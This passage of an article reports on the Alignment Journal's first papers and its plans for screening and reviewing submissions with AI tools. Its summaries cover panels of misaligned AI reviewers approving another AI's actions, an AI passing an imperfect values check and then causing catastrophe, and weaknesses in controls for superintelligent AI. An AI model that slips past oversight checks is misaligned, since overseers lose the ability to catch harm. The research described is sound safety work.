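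One of the first four papers, *Delegating Authorization to Misaligned Agents*, examines when a person can safely let a panel of AI reviewers approve another AI's actions, even if no reviewer shares the person's goals. Suppose the person values speed and safety equally. One reviewer cares only about speed and another only about safety, and each approves proposals that improve on the status quo by its own measure. If both must approve, the person can't end up worse off than under the status quo.

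If the panel tolerates one objection, a proposal that gains 1 unit of speed and loses 5 units of safety is approved, leaving the person 4 units worse off. With two reviewers of each kind, tolerating one objection is safe again, because at least one reviewer of each kind must have approved. The paper calls this property "k-robust coalitional alignment", where k is the number of objections allowed. It holds if, after removing any k reviewers, some weighted sum of the remaining reviewers' goals still matches the person's goals, apart from a term that never hurts the person. The paper proves that this condition is necessary and sufficient for the approval rule to be safe.

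The new definition is at least as interesting as the proof, and a reader could understand it without having seen any particular AI model. The paper also includes an exact theorem and experiments, so a machine-learning conference might well have accepted it.

Another submission, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem by Richens and colleagues to agents that see only part of their world and act partly at random. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* gives conditions under which an AI system passes an imperfect check on its values and then causes a catastrophe by optimizing too hard. The fourth, *Superalignment Anti-Literature Review*, surveys the weaknesses of proposed methods for controlling superintelligent AI. Three of the four papers center on formal results, and none offers only a definition or a problem statement.

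Four papers are too few to tell what the journal will attract, and the editors had invited the earliest authors. But agent foundations could hardly fill a journal alone, since a group as small as MIRI's might produce only about two papers a year. The editors also invite work on other subjects, including learning theory, mechanism design, statistical physics and moral philosophy. That should bring in enough papers, though agent foundations may be a small part of the journal.

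### Too many papers

The preprint server arXiv, where most computer scientists post papers before peer review, has already had to restrict what it accepts because of the volume of submissions. In October 2025 it announced that its computer science section would take review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them.

A limit on how many papers each person could submit would hardly affect people who spend a year or more on a definition. arXiv's rule on position papers is more of a problem for them, because a moderator could easily take a conceptual essay for one. The Alignment Journal requires a signed preprint on arXiv or one of four other archives, and a post on the Alignment Forum doesn't count. Without an exception, such an essay might need peer review before arXiv would post it, while the journal would need the preprint before reviewing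 it. The editors make exceptions for kinds of paper that the appropriate archive refuses, and a decision theorist could use PhilPapers instead.

The journal lets authors and reviewers use language models freely but holds them responsible for what they submit. Riedel expects editors to use their own judgment at first to reject poor submissions, whether or not AI wrote them, and doesn't know how soon they will need automated help.

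One reader suggested that authors pay a deposit and lose it if their paper turned out to be slop. An editor liked the idea but thought university administrations would object. The editor pointed to the physics journal *Quantum*, which readily waives its fee and had apparently managed with ordinary desk rejection.

If submissions surge, the Alignment Journal plans to use software to look for errors that an editor can check quickly, such as a false step in a proof or a missing reply to a standard objection. Once the editors trust the software, it could return flawed papers automatically, and the authors could resubmit after considering the criticism. The editors may also use AI-text detectors, but only to flag papers for a closer look.

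Specialized AI reports cost about $30 to $50 each, so using them to screen 1,000 bad papers would cost at least $30,000, enough to pay for human review of ten papers at $3,000 each. The editors therefore want to run a cheaper check first. For papers that go to review, they intend to show reviewers an AI report only after the reviewers have submitted their own, so that it doesn't anchor them.

The best evidence on AI reviews comes from AAAI-26, an AI conference that gave each of 22,977 submissions one clearly labeled AI review. The reviews had no scores and cost less than $1 a paper. In a survey, authors and committee members rated them higher than human reviews on six of nine measures, most of all for finding technical errors. The most common complaint was poor judgment of novelty and significance. Only 13.8% of reviewers said the AI review had changed their evaluation. People who chose to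 answer the survey may not be typical, and the models available now are much stronger than those AAAI used.

A good error screen would stop a paper with a broken proof but pass one with correct theorems about a pointless definition. Papers with pointless definitions are the greater threat to a journal of foundations, because a human has to think hard to see what is wrong with them.

AI feedback may do more good when it goes to the reviewers. ICLR tried this in 2025 with more than 20,000 randomly chosen reviews, using a program that privately pointed out vague comments and complaints the paper had already answered. About 27% of the reviewers who received suggestions revised their reviews, and in blind comparisons evaluators preferred the revised version 89% of the time. The Alignment Journal wants to try something similar, with editors checking the suggestions first. For conceptual papers,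 it would be useful to ask reviewers who call a definition "unclear" for a case that the definition doesn't settle.
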